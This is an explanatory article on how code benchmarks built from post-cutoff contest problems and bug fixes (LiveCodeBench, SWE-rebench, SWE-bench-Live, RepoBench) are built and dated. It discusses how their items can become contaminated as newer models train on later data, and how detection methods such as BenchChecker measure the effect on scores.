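# Do code benchmarks built from post-cutoff code stay uncontaminated as models are updated?

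## What is a post-cutoff code benchmark, and what would contaminate it?

A code benchmark is a set of programming tasks, each with a way to grade the answer, that researchers use to test and compare AI models. A post-cutoff benchmark uses only code or problems dated after the tested model's training data ends. The reasoning is that a model cannot have memorised an answer nobody had written when its developer collected the data. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to programming contest problems, and SWE-rebench applies it to bug fixes from public software projects.

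Fixed sets of tasks on the open web have become less reliable as tests over time, because AI developers gather training data from the same web. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which had been a standard test of AI bug fixing, partly because leading models could reproduce some of the answers.

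Buyers, researchers and safety evaluators all rely on these scores. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that buyers of coding tools may choose them using leaderboards, the public tables that rank models by result. Researchers use the same scores to measure progress, and *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) warns that contaminated scores can mislead model comparisons, deployment decisions and policy. Safety evaluators are interested because a model that can do software engineering unaided may also be able to do other things unaided. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) called autonomous software engineering a key component of one risk level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. An inflated score makes a model look more capable than it is,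 so the immediate danger for safety evaluation is a false alarm rather than a missed threat. But it also distorts the trend used to make forecasts, and OpenAI has since acknowledged that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments for treating a system as safe.

### Training and its cutoff

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they train the model on a very large corpus of text, much of it from the internet. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the usual objective, which is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The corpus includes source code, so pretraining in effect trains the model to reproduce source files token by token.

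Post-training then tunes the model on narrower material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two methods that matter for code. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on selected examples, such as worked solutions to programming problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks that a program can check, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. A test item can enter the training data during either pretraining or post-training. Pretraining data may include it simply because the dataset is so large, while post-training data may resemble benchmark tasks because developers want the model to be good at that kind of work.

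Outsiders rarely know exactly what a model was trained on. Anthropic, for example, describes the training data of its Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and other sources such as synthetic data from other models. Many developers do publish a training cutoff, the date after which they say the training data contain nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* overview page lists a training data cutoff of January 2026 for that model, which was released on 9 June. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a cutoff of June 2026 for the successor, which was released on 1 September.

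Anthropic also lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is fullest and most dependable. For both of these models, it is the same as the training data cutoff. When the two dates differ, the training data cutoff is the relevant one for contamination, because even sparse data from the last few months could include a particular bug fix.

### From a bug report to a graded task

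Much of the world's public code is on GitHub, a website for hosting and sharing software projects, and the vocabulary of code benchmarks comes from there. A repository, which GitHub likens to a project's folder, holds all the project's files and each file's revision history. A commit is one saved change to those files, with a record of who made it and when. An issue is a suggestion, task or question about the project, very often a bug report. A pull request proposes a change, such as a fix for an issue. The project's collaborators discuss it and either reject it or merge it, which applies the change to the main version of the code. Anyone can fork a public repository to get a personal copy that they can change as they like.

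According to OpenAI, each task in SWE-bench, the 2023 benchmark that SWE-bench Verified is based on, is built from an issue and the pull request that resolved it. The builders restore the repository to its state before the fix, then give the model the old code and the issue text. The model has to produce a change without seeing the reference solution, which is the fix that the human developers merged, or the tests that grade the attempt. Some of those tests fail on the broken code and pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, and they catch changes that break something else. The model gets credit for the task only if every test passes.

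Contest problems are simpler to grade. The model reads a problem statement with a few sample inputs and outputs and writes a program, which the benchmark's software then runs on hidden inputs. LiveCodeBench averages more than 18 hidden inputs per problem. Here too, a single failure makes the whole answer count as incorrect.

The headline figure is the pass rate, the share of test items that the model solves. Since a model may answer the same question differently on different tries, Jain and colleagues generate ten programs for each problem and average. If *N* is the number of problems and *c*ᵢ the number of the ten programs for problem *i* that pass every test, then

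pass@1 = (1/*N*) × Σ (*c*ᵢ / 10),

where "@1" indicates that the figure estimates success on a single attempt.

### What counts as contamination

A test item here means one task together with the tests or reference answer used to grade it. An item is contaminated for a model if the model's training data included the item, its solution, or an equivalent of either, so that the model's score partly reflects earlier exposure to that material. Otherwise, the item is clean for that model.

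The simplest form of contamination is an exact duplicate, a training text that contains the test item word for word, apart from formatting. Developers can look for duplicates by matching strings of text, but this doesn't always find them. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) examined the public training data of the model Olmo 3 and found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, verbatim in one post-training dataset. Olmo's developers have since corrected the error.

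A semantic duplicate poses or solves the same problem in different words or code. For example, one item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list into a single list of elements. The reference solution loops through a stack of unfinished lists. Spiesberger and colleagues found a training text with a function that does the same job by calling itself on each inner list. The two programs share so little text that a string search would miss the match, but anyone who has learned one can solve the other. The researchers found at least one semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data for every MBPP item and for 76% of the test problems they took from Codeforces, a contest site. The MBPP figure is unsurprising, since flattening a list is a textbook exercise. The Codeforces figure is more troubling, although the researchers' definition is broad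 enough to include training examples that pose a more general task or supply the key insight.

A test item with cosmetic changes, such as altered spacing, a synonym or an added opening sentence, falls between these two. Chen and colleagues note a debate over whether this is contamination, because it is hard to tell recall from reasoning, and decide that it is. It also counts under the definition above, because the altered text is an equivalent of the item.

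Exposure to the solution without the question is less obvious, but it is probably the usual case for bug fixes. Code usually enters a training corpus as a snapshot, a copy of a repository as it stood on one date. Wu and colleagues explain that model developers prefer recent snapshots because models trained on old ones tend to call functions that no longer exist in current software. A snapshot taken after a bug fix contains the repaired code, but not the issue or any label marking the repair. A model trained on that snapshot learns the corrected function, so when a benchmark later presents the broken version, the corrected one is already a likely continuation. Wu and colleagues found the fixes for 78.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified in The Stack v2, a very large public collection of code for training.

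A model can get help with a task even from prose that includes neither the issue nor the fix. OpenAI describes a task from Django, a widely used web framework, whose tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue text does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, solved the task, and its written reasoning included a reference to a parameter of that name, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django announced the parameter in its release notes for version 4.1.

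### Why exposure raises scores

OpenAI compares contamination to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. They may not memorise everything, but they will do better than students who never saw them. Seeing the original fix can also help a model pass tests that reject other correct fixes. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models had failed to solve consistently, and found that 35.5% had tests of this kind, which required particular implementation details. A model can't work out those details through skill alone, but it may know them if it has seen the original fix.

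To calculate the effect on a pass rate in the simplest case, suppose a model would solve a share *p* of all items without exposure, but a fraction *f* of the items are contaminated and it solves those at a higher rate *q*. Its reported pass rate is then (1 − *f*)*p* + *fq*, which exceeds the true rate by *f*(*q* − *p*). If a fifth of the items are contaminated, *p* is 50% and *q* is 80%, the reported rate is 56%, six points too high. Gaps of that size can separate neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

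That sum assumes that exposure helps only on the exposed items, which may understate its effect. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MBPP and then tested it on both halves. Exact duplicates raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the exposed half and 9 points on the unexposed half. Semantic duplicates raised it by 2 points on the exposed half and 7 points on the unexposed half. It is odd that the unexposed half gained more in the second case, and the difference may be partly noise. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not change, so the model seems to have improved on MBPP-style questions but not at programming in general. If the same holds elsewhere, removing the contaminated items from a benchmark does not fully remove the effect of contamination on its scores.

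### One bug fix, two models

Suppose the maintainers of a public project merge a bug fix on 10 March 2026, and a benchmark builder turns it into a test item. Claude Fable 5 has a January cutoff. If the date is right and the fix is new, the model's training data cannot contain the fix, so the item is clean for that model. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, has a June cutoff. Its training data could include a snapshot of the project from April or May that contains the repaired code, so the item may no longer be clean. It would still be clean if Anthropic left the repository out, or if a later rewrite removed the repaired lines before anyone took the snapshot, but outsiders have no simple way to find out.

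The item's text, tests and date are the same in both evaluations, but it has gone from safe to doubtful in under six months because a different model is taking it. An item is therefore clean only with respect to a particular model, and a claim that a benchmark is contamination-free is incomplete unless it names the model. If Fable 5.1 beats Fable 5 on items from March, the margin could come from skill, exposure to the items, or both. A fair comparison needs a window, the range of dates from which the items come, that opens after the later of the two models' cutoffs. Jain and colleagues attach a release date to every problem so that they can choose such windows.

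A benchmark is "post-cutoff" if its code is dated after a model's training cutoff, and "clean" if the model's training corpus doesn't contain that code. Outsiders usually cannot inspect the corpus, and dates are only evidence of what it contains. Inferring that a benchmark is clean because it is post-cutoff can fail in three ways.

The model can change when a developer trains a successor on newer data, as in the example, or continues training the model it has already released. Bengio and colleagues describe continual fine-tuning as a common way to keep a large model up to date without repeating pretraining. In both cases, the model's training data can come to extend to the item's date or beyond. The remedy is to use newer items, which works only as long as someone keeps producing them.

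The stated cutoff is the developer's own description of its data, and it can be wrong. Some developers publish no cutoff, so researchers have to substitute another date. Jain and colleagues use the model's release date, while Wu and colleagues assume a cutoff three months before release. The release date is the more cautious choice. If the real cutoff is later than the assumed one, some items that look post-cutoff are not, and this can't be detected from the score. Leaving some months between the stated cutoff and the oldest item offers some protection but reduces the number of items.

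Post-cutoff code can also be a copy of older code. A commit's date records when someone saved a change in one repository, which may be years after someone else wrote the same lines in another. Wu and colleagues found an example in RepoBench, a code-completion benchmark, among repositories from the last three months of 2023. One repository gathers several Java teaching projects, and a project with the same name and similar content had been on GitHub since 2018. Their test for signs of memorisation flagged the repository in all three models they examined, although it was created after each model's reported cutoff. Contamination of this kind could occur even if the cutoffs were accurate and the models unchanged, and a later window would not help if it also included copies of older code.

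## How are these benchmarks built and dated?

A post-cutoff benchmark needs new tasks, a way to grade solutions and a date for each task. The tasks have come from programming contests, newly created repositories and recently fixed bugs. The source affects how solutions are graded, how much of the surrounding code may already be in a model's training data, and which of several possible dates a task gets.

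### Contest problems

LiveCodeBench gets its problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, three websites that hold regular programming contests. Contests are convenient because the organisers publish each problem on a known day and thousands of people then attempt it, which tends to expose unclear wording. Jain and colleagues wrote programs that copy the problems from these sites, along with tests and a correct solution where the site provides them. They record the contest date as the problem's release date.

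They then discard problems that software can't grade by comparing outputs. They remove problems with images, and use keyword searches to find interactive problems and those that accept more than one correct output. In CodeContests, an earlier benchmark, about a quarter of the problems accept several outputs, so a grader that expects a particular one will fail some correct programs. Jain and colleagues also leave out the hardest problems, because a problem that no model can solve doesn't help to compare models. They found Codeforces problems considerably harder than the rest, so they draw mainly on LeetCode and AtCoder.

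When a site did not publish its hidden tests, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write short programs that generate valid inputs for the problem. The tests also include some large inputs, on which correct but slow programs run out of time. The only manual steps are adjusting the difficulty settings and the keyword filters.

A problem can supply up to four kinds of test item. The main kind is the programming task described earlier. In the second, the model tries to repair its own failed program using the error message. In the third, it predicts the output of a given program. In the fourth, it works out the correct output for a given input from the problem statement alone. All of these items have the contest's date. Because they come from the same problem, a model that saw that problem and its solution in training could score higher on several LiveCodeBench tasks.

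Jain and colleagues score each model on problems from contests held after its training cutoff. They keep older problems for use with older models, and readers can change the date range in a web interface and compare the results. If a model has no published cutoff, they use its release date instead. For example, they used the official cutoff of November 2023 for GPT-4o, but the release date of September 2023 for a coding model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Training must end before release, so that choice probably excluded some problems that were not in the DeepSeek model's training data.

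### Whole repositories

RepoBench v1.1 uses entire repositories created between October and December 2023. For each test item, the model is given the part of a file before a missing line, along with snippets from other files in the repository, and has to write that line. Grading only compares the model's line with the original as text, so a builder can make items from almost any repository without installing the project or running tests.

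Grading by comparison also rewards memory more directly than grading by tests. A model can pass the tests with a fix quite unlike the original, but an exact match requires the same line the original programmer wrote. Skill is enough to produce a predictable line, but a model that has seen the file has a clear advantage when the line contains an arbitrary name or number.

One advantage of dating a whole repository is that, if all its code is new, the model wasn't trained on the missing line or anything around it. A bug fix usually comes from a project that has been public for years, so even when the fix is new, the model may have been trained on much of the project's older code. That exposure isn't contamination as defined here, since it includes neither the item nor an equivalent, but it may still raise the score.

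The drawback is that a new repository can contain old code, as with the Java teaching projects that Wu and colleagues found in RepoBench.

### Resolved issues

SWE-bench came from only 12 repositories, and its builders set up the software for each by hand. Two groups have since automated the process so that they can keep adding recent bugs. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Nebius, a cloud computing company. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Microsoft called SWE-bench-Live. Both systems start with Python projects and follow much the same steps.

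**Collection and filtering.** Badertdinov and colleagues begin with GitHub Archive, a public daily log of GitHub activity, and look for issues that a merged pull request resolved. They keep projects that are mostly Python and have a licence that permits broad reuse. The issue description must be longer than ten characters. The pull request must change between 1 and 15 files and add or alter tests as well as other code, because those tests will grade the model's attempt. The pipeline then splits the developers' changes into a test patch and a solution patch, which becomes the reference solution.

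Zhang and colleagues apply similar rules to the pull requests but only use projects with more than 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and more than 200 forks. Such popular projects probably have clearer issues and better tests. They are also more likely to be in a training corpus, and every fork is another public place from which a corpus could pick up the fix. SWE-rebench starts with a wider range of projects, over 30,000 repositories, so its tasks probably include more obscure code.

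**Building the environment.** A bug fix from last year may work only with last year's versions of the libraries the project depends on, so the builders have to recreate a suitable environment to run the tests. They package it in a container, an isolated bundle of software that runs the same way on any machine. This step used to take the most human labour, and both groups used language models to do it.

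In SWE-rebench, a model reads files such as the installation guide and writes up to three candidate recipes for installing the project. If a recipe fails, the model revises it using the error messages. Tasks from the same version of a project share an environment, which saves work but assumes that the project's requirements did not change much within that version. Zhang and colleagues instead build an environment for each snapshot. Their tool, RepoLaunch, is an AI agent that types commands into a container and reads the results until the project's own tests run. Another agent then checks the outcome. The researchers connect RepoLaunch to a modified package index, which they call a time machine, that offers only library versions released by the date of the old code.

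The pipeline checks each task by running its tests before and after applying the human developers' fix. Suppose a function crashes when it receives an empty list, and the pull request that repairs it adds a test with an empty list. On the old code, the new test should fail and a test with an ordinary list should pass. After the fix, both should pass. If the new test passes on the old code, it does not detect the bug, and the pipeline discards the task. Badertdinov and colleagues require at least one test to go from failing to passing, and they reject the task if any test still fails after the fix. Zhang and colleagues repeat the whole check several times and keep only tasks with consistent results, because some tests pass or fail at random.

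**Quality labels.** The check shows that the tests accept the reference solution, but they might still reject a different correct fix. OpenAI paid people to look for such problems in SWE-bench Verified. Badertdinov and colleagues had over 21,000 tasks in their first release, too many to review by hand, so they trained a language model on those human annotations to predict whether the issue is clear, how hard the task is, and whether the tests are fair.

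Their figures suggest that the labels are only a rough guide. On 413 validation examples, the model labelled difficulty correctly 81% of the time and the clarity of the issue 79% of the time. But 329 of the 413 examples had the same clarity label, so always choosing that label would have been right 80% of the time. The model labelled the fairness of the tests correctly 67% of the time, against 56% for always choosing the more common label. The fairness label is the most relevant to contamination, because unfair tests favour a model that has seen the original fix.

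In its February 2026 update, SWE-rebench (2026) took another approach to that problem and began to supply, for some tasks, the names and descriptions of functions that the tests call directly. Models that have never seen the fix then have the same information about those names as models that have seen it. In its account of the method, the project still warns that its automatic process lets through some tasks that are badly described or impossible, so success rates may be lower than on SWE-bench Verified. A model's lower score on the newer benchmark therefore isn't enough to show that its score on the older one came from contamination.

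### Which date a task gets

The contest date can be used to date both a contest problem and its solutions, because organisers normally keep the problem private until the contest and solutions appear soon afterwards.

A bug fix has several dates. For example, a user might open an issue on 3 February, a developer might post a pull request on 20 February, and the maintainers might merge it on 10 March. A snapshot of the project's main code from 1 March would not contain the fix, but a training corpus that included pull requests or the developer's fork could contain it as early as 20 February. Dating the task by the merge is therefore risky, because the solution was already public. The issue date is the most cautious of the three, because usually nothing specific to the task exists before it.

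SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live both date each task by its issue. SWE-rebench also tracks the pull request's creation date. Both projects use commit dates to determine which version of the code the model receives and which libraries go with it.

Some tasks may not have an issue date in future. Badertdinov and colleagues plan to extend their method to pull requests that have no linked issue, and Nebius' *SWE-rebench-V2* collection already includes a dataset of 126,000 entries labelled "PRs". For tasks without an issue, the pull request's date is the natural substitute, but it is slightly less cautious because the developer may have published the code on a fork earlier.

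Wu and colleagues, who aim to detect contamination in existing benchmarks, date the fix itself. They check whether a corpus builder was taking snapshots while the repaired lines were in the project, from the commit that introduced them until any later commit that removed them. This is closer to what determines exposure than the issue date is, but it requires the project's full history and an estimate of when the snapshots were taken. The issue date is enough for a benchmark builder who only wants to pick new tasks.

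### What the date has to follow

A date is useful only in comparison with something about the model, and here the four benchmarks differ more than their descriptions suggest.

| Benchmark | What the date marks | What the builders compare it with | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | The contest | The model's training cutoff, or its release if the cutoff is unknown | May 2023 to August 2024, in the 2025 paper |
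| RepoBench v1.1 | Creation of the repository | Nothing automatic; the window is fixed | October to December 2023 |
| SWE-rebench | Creation of the issue | The model's release | March to part of May 2026 |
| SWE-bench-Live | Creation of the issue | A fixed start date, 1 January 2024 | January 2024 to April 2025, for the original Python tasks |

When a benchmark covers a fixed range of dates, whoever runs it has to compare those dates with each model's training cutoff. This matters for SWE-bench-Live, on which Zhang and colleagues tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The benchmark covers issues from 1 January 2024 to 20 April 2025, all of them later than the cutoff that Jain and colleagues give for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 was released on 14 April 2025, so only the issues from the last few days are certain to be too late for its training. A smaller set of 300 tasks, published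 for cheaper testing, covers issues from October 2024 to March 2025, all before GPT-4.1's release.

The benchmarks' collection periods vary widely in age. RepoBench v1.1's ended almost three years ago. SWE-bench-Live (2025) announced an enlarged dataset on its home page in June 2025, and its leaderboard still showed a date range ending in April 2025 when the project was already working on newer collections. According to its listing on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, SWE-bench-Live updated its sets for other programming languages and for the Windows operating system in early 2026.

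SWE-rebench has the most recent tasks with known dates. Its February 2026 leaderboard covered 57 problems from 46 repositories, and AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports a later batch of 110 Python tasks from March, April and part of May. Another update extended the benchmark to Go, Java, Rust and TypeScript, according to Daily News' *SWE-rebench Benchmark Releases Multilingual Update for Software Engineering Tasks*, which gives no dates for the tasks.

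The problems in the LiveCodeBench paper, RepoBench v1.1 and the original SWE-bench-Live all predate the cutoff of a model such as Claude Fable 5, which is January 2026, while the SWE-rebench tasks from March to May come after it.

### Where the two rules disagree

Those SWE-rebench tasks also illustrate the difference between using a model's cutoff and using its release date. For example, an evaluator might want to test Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, on an issue from 20 April 2026 whose fix the maintainers merged on 4 May.

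Under LiveCodeBench's rule, the item counts because the issue's date, 20 April, is after the January cutoff. Under SWE-rebench's rule, the evaluator marks the result as potentially contaminated because the issue predates 9 June. Results on the rest of the batch get the same mark, since all of it predates June.

LiveCodeBench uses an item if it is dated after the model's cutoff, while SWE-rebench leaves an item unmarked if it is dated on or after the model's release. Since a developer can't release a model before collecting its training data, the cutoff comes first, and the rules disagree only about items dated after the cutoff and before the release. For Claude Fable 5, this period runs from the start of February to 8 June, a little over four months. For Claude Fable 5.1, which has a June cutoff and a 1 September release, it is two months.

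The accuracy of the cutoff determines which rule is right about the April issue. If Anthropic used no data from after January at any stage of training, the item is clean (assuming the fix was original) and SWE-rebench's mark is a false alarm. If some newer material got in during post-training, LiveCodeBench's rule would admit an item that might be contaminated. The release date is public, unlike the contents of the training data, and a bug report written after that date cannot have been in the model's pre-release training data.

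The stricter rule delays testing, because there are no unmarked tasks on the day a model comes out and the evaluator has to wait for programmers to report and fix new bugs. A cutoff rule makes several months of tasks available that day, when people most want to know how good the model is.

The SWE-rebench team does not wait for tasks newer than a model before scoring it. On 20 March 2026 it added OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which has a version date of 5 March, to its leaderboard and scored it on tasks from February. All 57 tasks were older than the model, so the result was potentially contaminated under the project's rule. GPT-5.4 ranked fifth, at 62.8%, against 65.3% for the leader, Claude Opus 4.6. The project highlights such results in red but does not remove them or adjust the ranking. Readers who want to compare two models without marked results have to choose a later window, if the team has tested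 both models on one.

### What the projects promise

All three projects that add new tasks have called their benchmarks "contamination-free". Jain and colleagues use the phrase in their title. Badertdinov and colleagues use it in their abstract, and their title includes "decontaminated evaluation". Zhang and colleagues also use it, but elsewhere in their paper they prefer "contamination-resistant", which is easier to defend.

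LiveCodeBench scores a model only on problems from contests held after the model's stated cutoff. This date filter is valuable because it removes the most obvious source of contamination without requiring access to the training data. However, a post-cutoff problem can still be contaminated in the three ways described earlier, and Jain and colleagues cannot rule these out for a model whose training data is secret. The filter therefore does not fully support the claim in their title that the evaluation is "contamination free."

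SWE-rebench gives a stronger assurance about the results it leaves unmarked, because it doesn't rely on developers' stated cutoffs, but it marks many results as potentially contaminated. In the paper's comparison of tasks from January and from March and April 2025, nine of the 13 model configurations came out after 1 March, so all their January scores were potentially contaminated under the paper's rule. "Decontaminated" is also a slightly odd word for this method, because it usually refers to searching a training set for copies of test items and removing them. Badertdinov and colleagues instead compare dates and attach warnings. Nebius' *SWE-rebench* announcement describes the method more accurately, as "explicit contamination tracking tied to model release dates".

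The project's descriptions of the rule are not always consistent. In the listing for *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard*, a set of 860 tasks divided by month, Andriushchenko (2026) writes that the team collects them "after model training cutoffs". No single collection can satisfy that for every model on the leaderboard, since each has its own cutoff. A user who runs a recent model on all 860 tasks would be testing it on a mixture of tasks from before and after its cutoff, and would have to separate the results by month to know which part of the score was post-cutoff.

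SWE-bench-Live's method guarantees the least about any particular model, because it ensures only that every issue in the dataset dates from 2024 or later. Zhang and colleagues say this is meant to "reduce the risk" of leakage. They also planned monthly updates from the start, which would let users choose issues newer than their model, but the updates offer no protection unless users make that choice.

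These date rules don't prevent a model from looking up the answer during the test. Doing so inflates scores in a similar way to contamination, although contamination concerns training data. Tasks built from new bug fixes are vulnerable because the solution is already public by the time of the test. The SWE-rebench team turns off web search for Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. A third agent, Junie, had no such setting, so the team checked by hand that its runs had not relied on web searches beyond the task's original GitHub repository. This exception is strange because the developers merged the fix into that repository.

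## What happens when later models are trained on data from after a test's date?

A merged bug fix usually stays in the software for a long time, so an AI company can add the answer to its training data the next time it collects the project's code, even if nobody copies the benchmark.

Tasks can soon stop being post-cutoff as new models are released. SWE-rebench's tasks from March to May 2026 were post-cutoff for Claude Fable 5, but not for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released less than three months later.

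### How often fixes reach the training data

Wu and colleagues compared six bug-fixing benchmarks with The Stack v2, which holds about 7.5 million Python and 8 million Java repositories collected up to September 2023. The collection included every source repository for four of the benchmarks. BugSwarm had the lowest share, at 85.2%. The collection included fewer of the individual fixes, between 62.4% and 78.9%, partly because maintainers sometimes delete or rewrite repaired code before anyone takes a snapshot.

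A fix can end up in the training data even after the project has rewritten that code. For about 3% of the tasks in the Python benchmarks and 10% to 12% in the Java ones, the fix was gone from the project's own code by the cutoff but was still somewhere in The Stack v2. Wu and colleagues attribute this to forks and other copies of outdated versions.

Most of the bugs in these benchmarks date from before 2023, so they predate the training cutoffs of current models. These benchmarks show what would happen to a post-cutoff benchmark if its builders stopped adding tasks.

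### How BenchChecker works

Outsiders can't search a secret training set for a fix. Comparing a model's fix with the reference solution is unreliable, because a capable model may work out the same fix from the issue, and a model that learned the fix in training may write it differently. Other methods use a model's token probabilities, which companies with closed models generally keep private.

BenchChecker needs only a model's text output, its training cutoff and the public history of the project. Wu and colleagues use two tests. The repository test checks for signs that the model trained on the project, and the patch test checks whether the project still contained the fix at the model's cutoff. They count a task as contaminated if both tests are positive.

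For the repository test, the researchers give the model the beginning of each of several code fragments from the project and see whether it can supply a particular next word. They sample many responses and count a hit if any contains the exact word. Each fragment should recur within the project, since models are more likely to memorise repeated text. The missing word should be rare in other projects and hard to guess from the context, which the researchers check with a small language model. Suitable fragments include duplicated blocks of code, repeated comments and unusual names that tend to occur together.

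A model that has never seen the project will still get some hits by guessing. If it does so at a rate *P*₀, the probability of getting at least *k* hits from *n* fragments is

*p* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *P*₀ⁱ × (1 − *P*₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* fragments out of *n*. Suppose that there are 20 fragments and the chance rate is 10%. A model that is only guessing would average two hits, and it would get six or more with a probability of about 0.011. Six hits are therefore fairly strong evidence that the model trained on the project. Four hits would give a *p* of about 0.13, which is weak evidence.

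The result is sensitive to the chance rate. Wu and colleagues got the best results with a rate of about 8% for Python and 20% for Java, a more repetitive language. At 20%, the same six hits would give a *p* of about 0.20, which is weak evidence. The researchers estimate the rate for a closed model from repositories newer than its cutoff, so they assume, as a post-cutoff benchmark does, that new code is unfamiliar to the model.

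The formula also treats the fragments as independent, but fragments from one project often resemble each other, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers remove near-duplicates to reduce this problem. Their full method also gives more weight to hits on rare and unpredictable words, which the simplified calculation above leaves out.

The patch test checks whether a code snapshot from the model's cutoff date already contains the fix, without involving the model being evaluated. The researchers strip comments and formatting from the reference solution, find the corresponding code in the snapshot, and use a separate model to score how similar the two are. If every part of the fix has a close match, they conclude that the snapshot contains it. If the comparison is inconclusive, they put the snapshot's version of the code into the old, broken program and run the benchmark's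 tests. If the tests pass, the snapshot contains an equivalent repair.

Wu and colleagues evaluated BenchChecker, a method for detecting contaminated tasks, on the open models StarCoder, StarCoder2 and CodeGen2. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen contaminated task higher than a randomly chosen clean one, was around 0.9. Four methods based on token probabilities had AUCs close to 0.5, which is what guessing would give. BenchChecker wrongly flagged at most about 10% of the clean tasks.

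In this evaluation, the researchers treat all three models as trained on The Stack v2, but the papers that introduced StarCoder and CodeGen2 appeared in May 2023, four months before that collection's cutoff, so those two models must have used older data. Most of the fixes are old enough that the labels are probably still mostly right, but the results for StarCoder2 are the most trustworthy. With that model, BenchChecker had an AUC of 0.945 on SWE-bench Verified and caught 97.9% of the contaminated tasks. On two of the Java benchmarks, it caught only about three quarters.

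### Scores without the exposed tasks

Wu and colleagues then applied BenchChecker to 123 submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and 36 to the Multi-SWE-bench leaderboard, using only Java tasks from the second benchmark. The repository test was positive for every closed model on every project in both benchmarks, which is unsurprising because the projects are popular open-source libraries. For those models, the patch test alone therefore determined which tasks counted as clean, and its result depends on the model's cutoff date rather than anything the model wrote.

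On SWE-bench Verified, the effect was largest on tasks that would take a developer one to four hours, which the researchers call medium difficulty, leaving aside the three tasks rated at more than four hours. After the researchers removed the contaminated tasks, the top ten submissions' scores on this group fell by 20% or more in relative terms. For example, one submission based on Claude 4 Sonnet went from 14 of 42 tasks (33%) to 6 of 25 (24%), a relative fall of 28%.

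Those numbers are too small for a precise estimate. If the Claude submission had solved one more of the 25 clean tasks, its fall would have been 16%. The ten submissions also aren't independent, because they attempted the same tasks and seven used Claude 4 models. On tasks rated at 15 minutes to an hour, which make up more than half of the benchmark, no score fell by more than 3.4%, and two rose. On the medium tasks in Multi-SWE-bench, the falls averaged about 40% but ranged from 16% to 76%.

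A model may fail to use a fix that was in its training data. Wu and colleagues found 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks that all ten top submissions failed even though the fix was probably in the training data. In 16 of these tasks, the submissions usually failed by looking for the bug in the wrong part of the project. Remembering a fix helps little if the model can't locate the faulty code, and the issue often doesn't include that location.

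### Why the effect appears to shrink

Across all difficulty levels, the best SWE-bench Verified score fell by about 40% in relative terms for a model released in 2023, but by only 5% for one released in 2025. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that newer models are better at solving problems they haven't seen. The table shows their results for seven of the models, with the fall in percentage points added.

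| Release | Model | Score on all tasks | Score on clean tasks | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 9.5 | 42.5% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | 15.8% | 9.4% | 6.4 | 40.7% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 47.2% | 33.3% | 13.9 | 29.4% |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 42.0% | 26.4% | 15.6 | 37.2% |
| May 2025 | Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% | 4.1 | 5.2% |
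| May 2025 | Claude 4 | 76.8% | 70.1% | 6.7 | 8.7% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 7.4 | 10.3% |

The decline is uneven, and much of it comes from dividing the loss by a higher score. Claude 3 and Claude 4 both lost between six and seven points, but that was 41% of Claude 3's score and only 9% of Claude 4's. Exposure also has less room to help a strong model, since one that would solve 75% of the tasks without it can gain at most 25 points.

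Some of the fall also comes from the clean tasks being harder. For GPT-5, tasks rated at one to four hours make up 14% of the clean set but 8% of the whole benchmark. If GPT-4 and GPT-5 had solved each difficulty group at their usual rates, their scores on the clean tasks would have been about 2.5 and 3 points lower than their overall scores. Difficulty therefore doesn't explain roughly 7 points of the fall for GPT-4 and 4 for GPT-5. Since each model had fewer than 150 clean tasks, this remaining difference could easily be chance.

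A more troubling possibility is that the tasks counted as clean are less clean for newer models. BenchChecker counted 128 tasks as clean for Claude 3 and 174 for Claude 4. The count rose because maintainers keep rewriting old code, so fewer of the original fixes are still in place by a later cutoff. But rewriting a project in 2025 does not remove the earlier version from data that an AI company collected in 2023. SWE-bench, including its solutions, has also been public since late 2023. A model trained on a copy of it would have seen the answers to the tasks counted as clean too, and BenchChecker would miss this because it looks for fixes only in the project's code. The gap between the two scores would then shrink because the model had seen nearly all the answers.

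Better generalisation is probably part of the reason the gap is small, since scores on the clean tasks rose from 13% to over 70%. But a small gap isn't good evidence that contamination no longer matters.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

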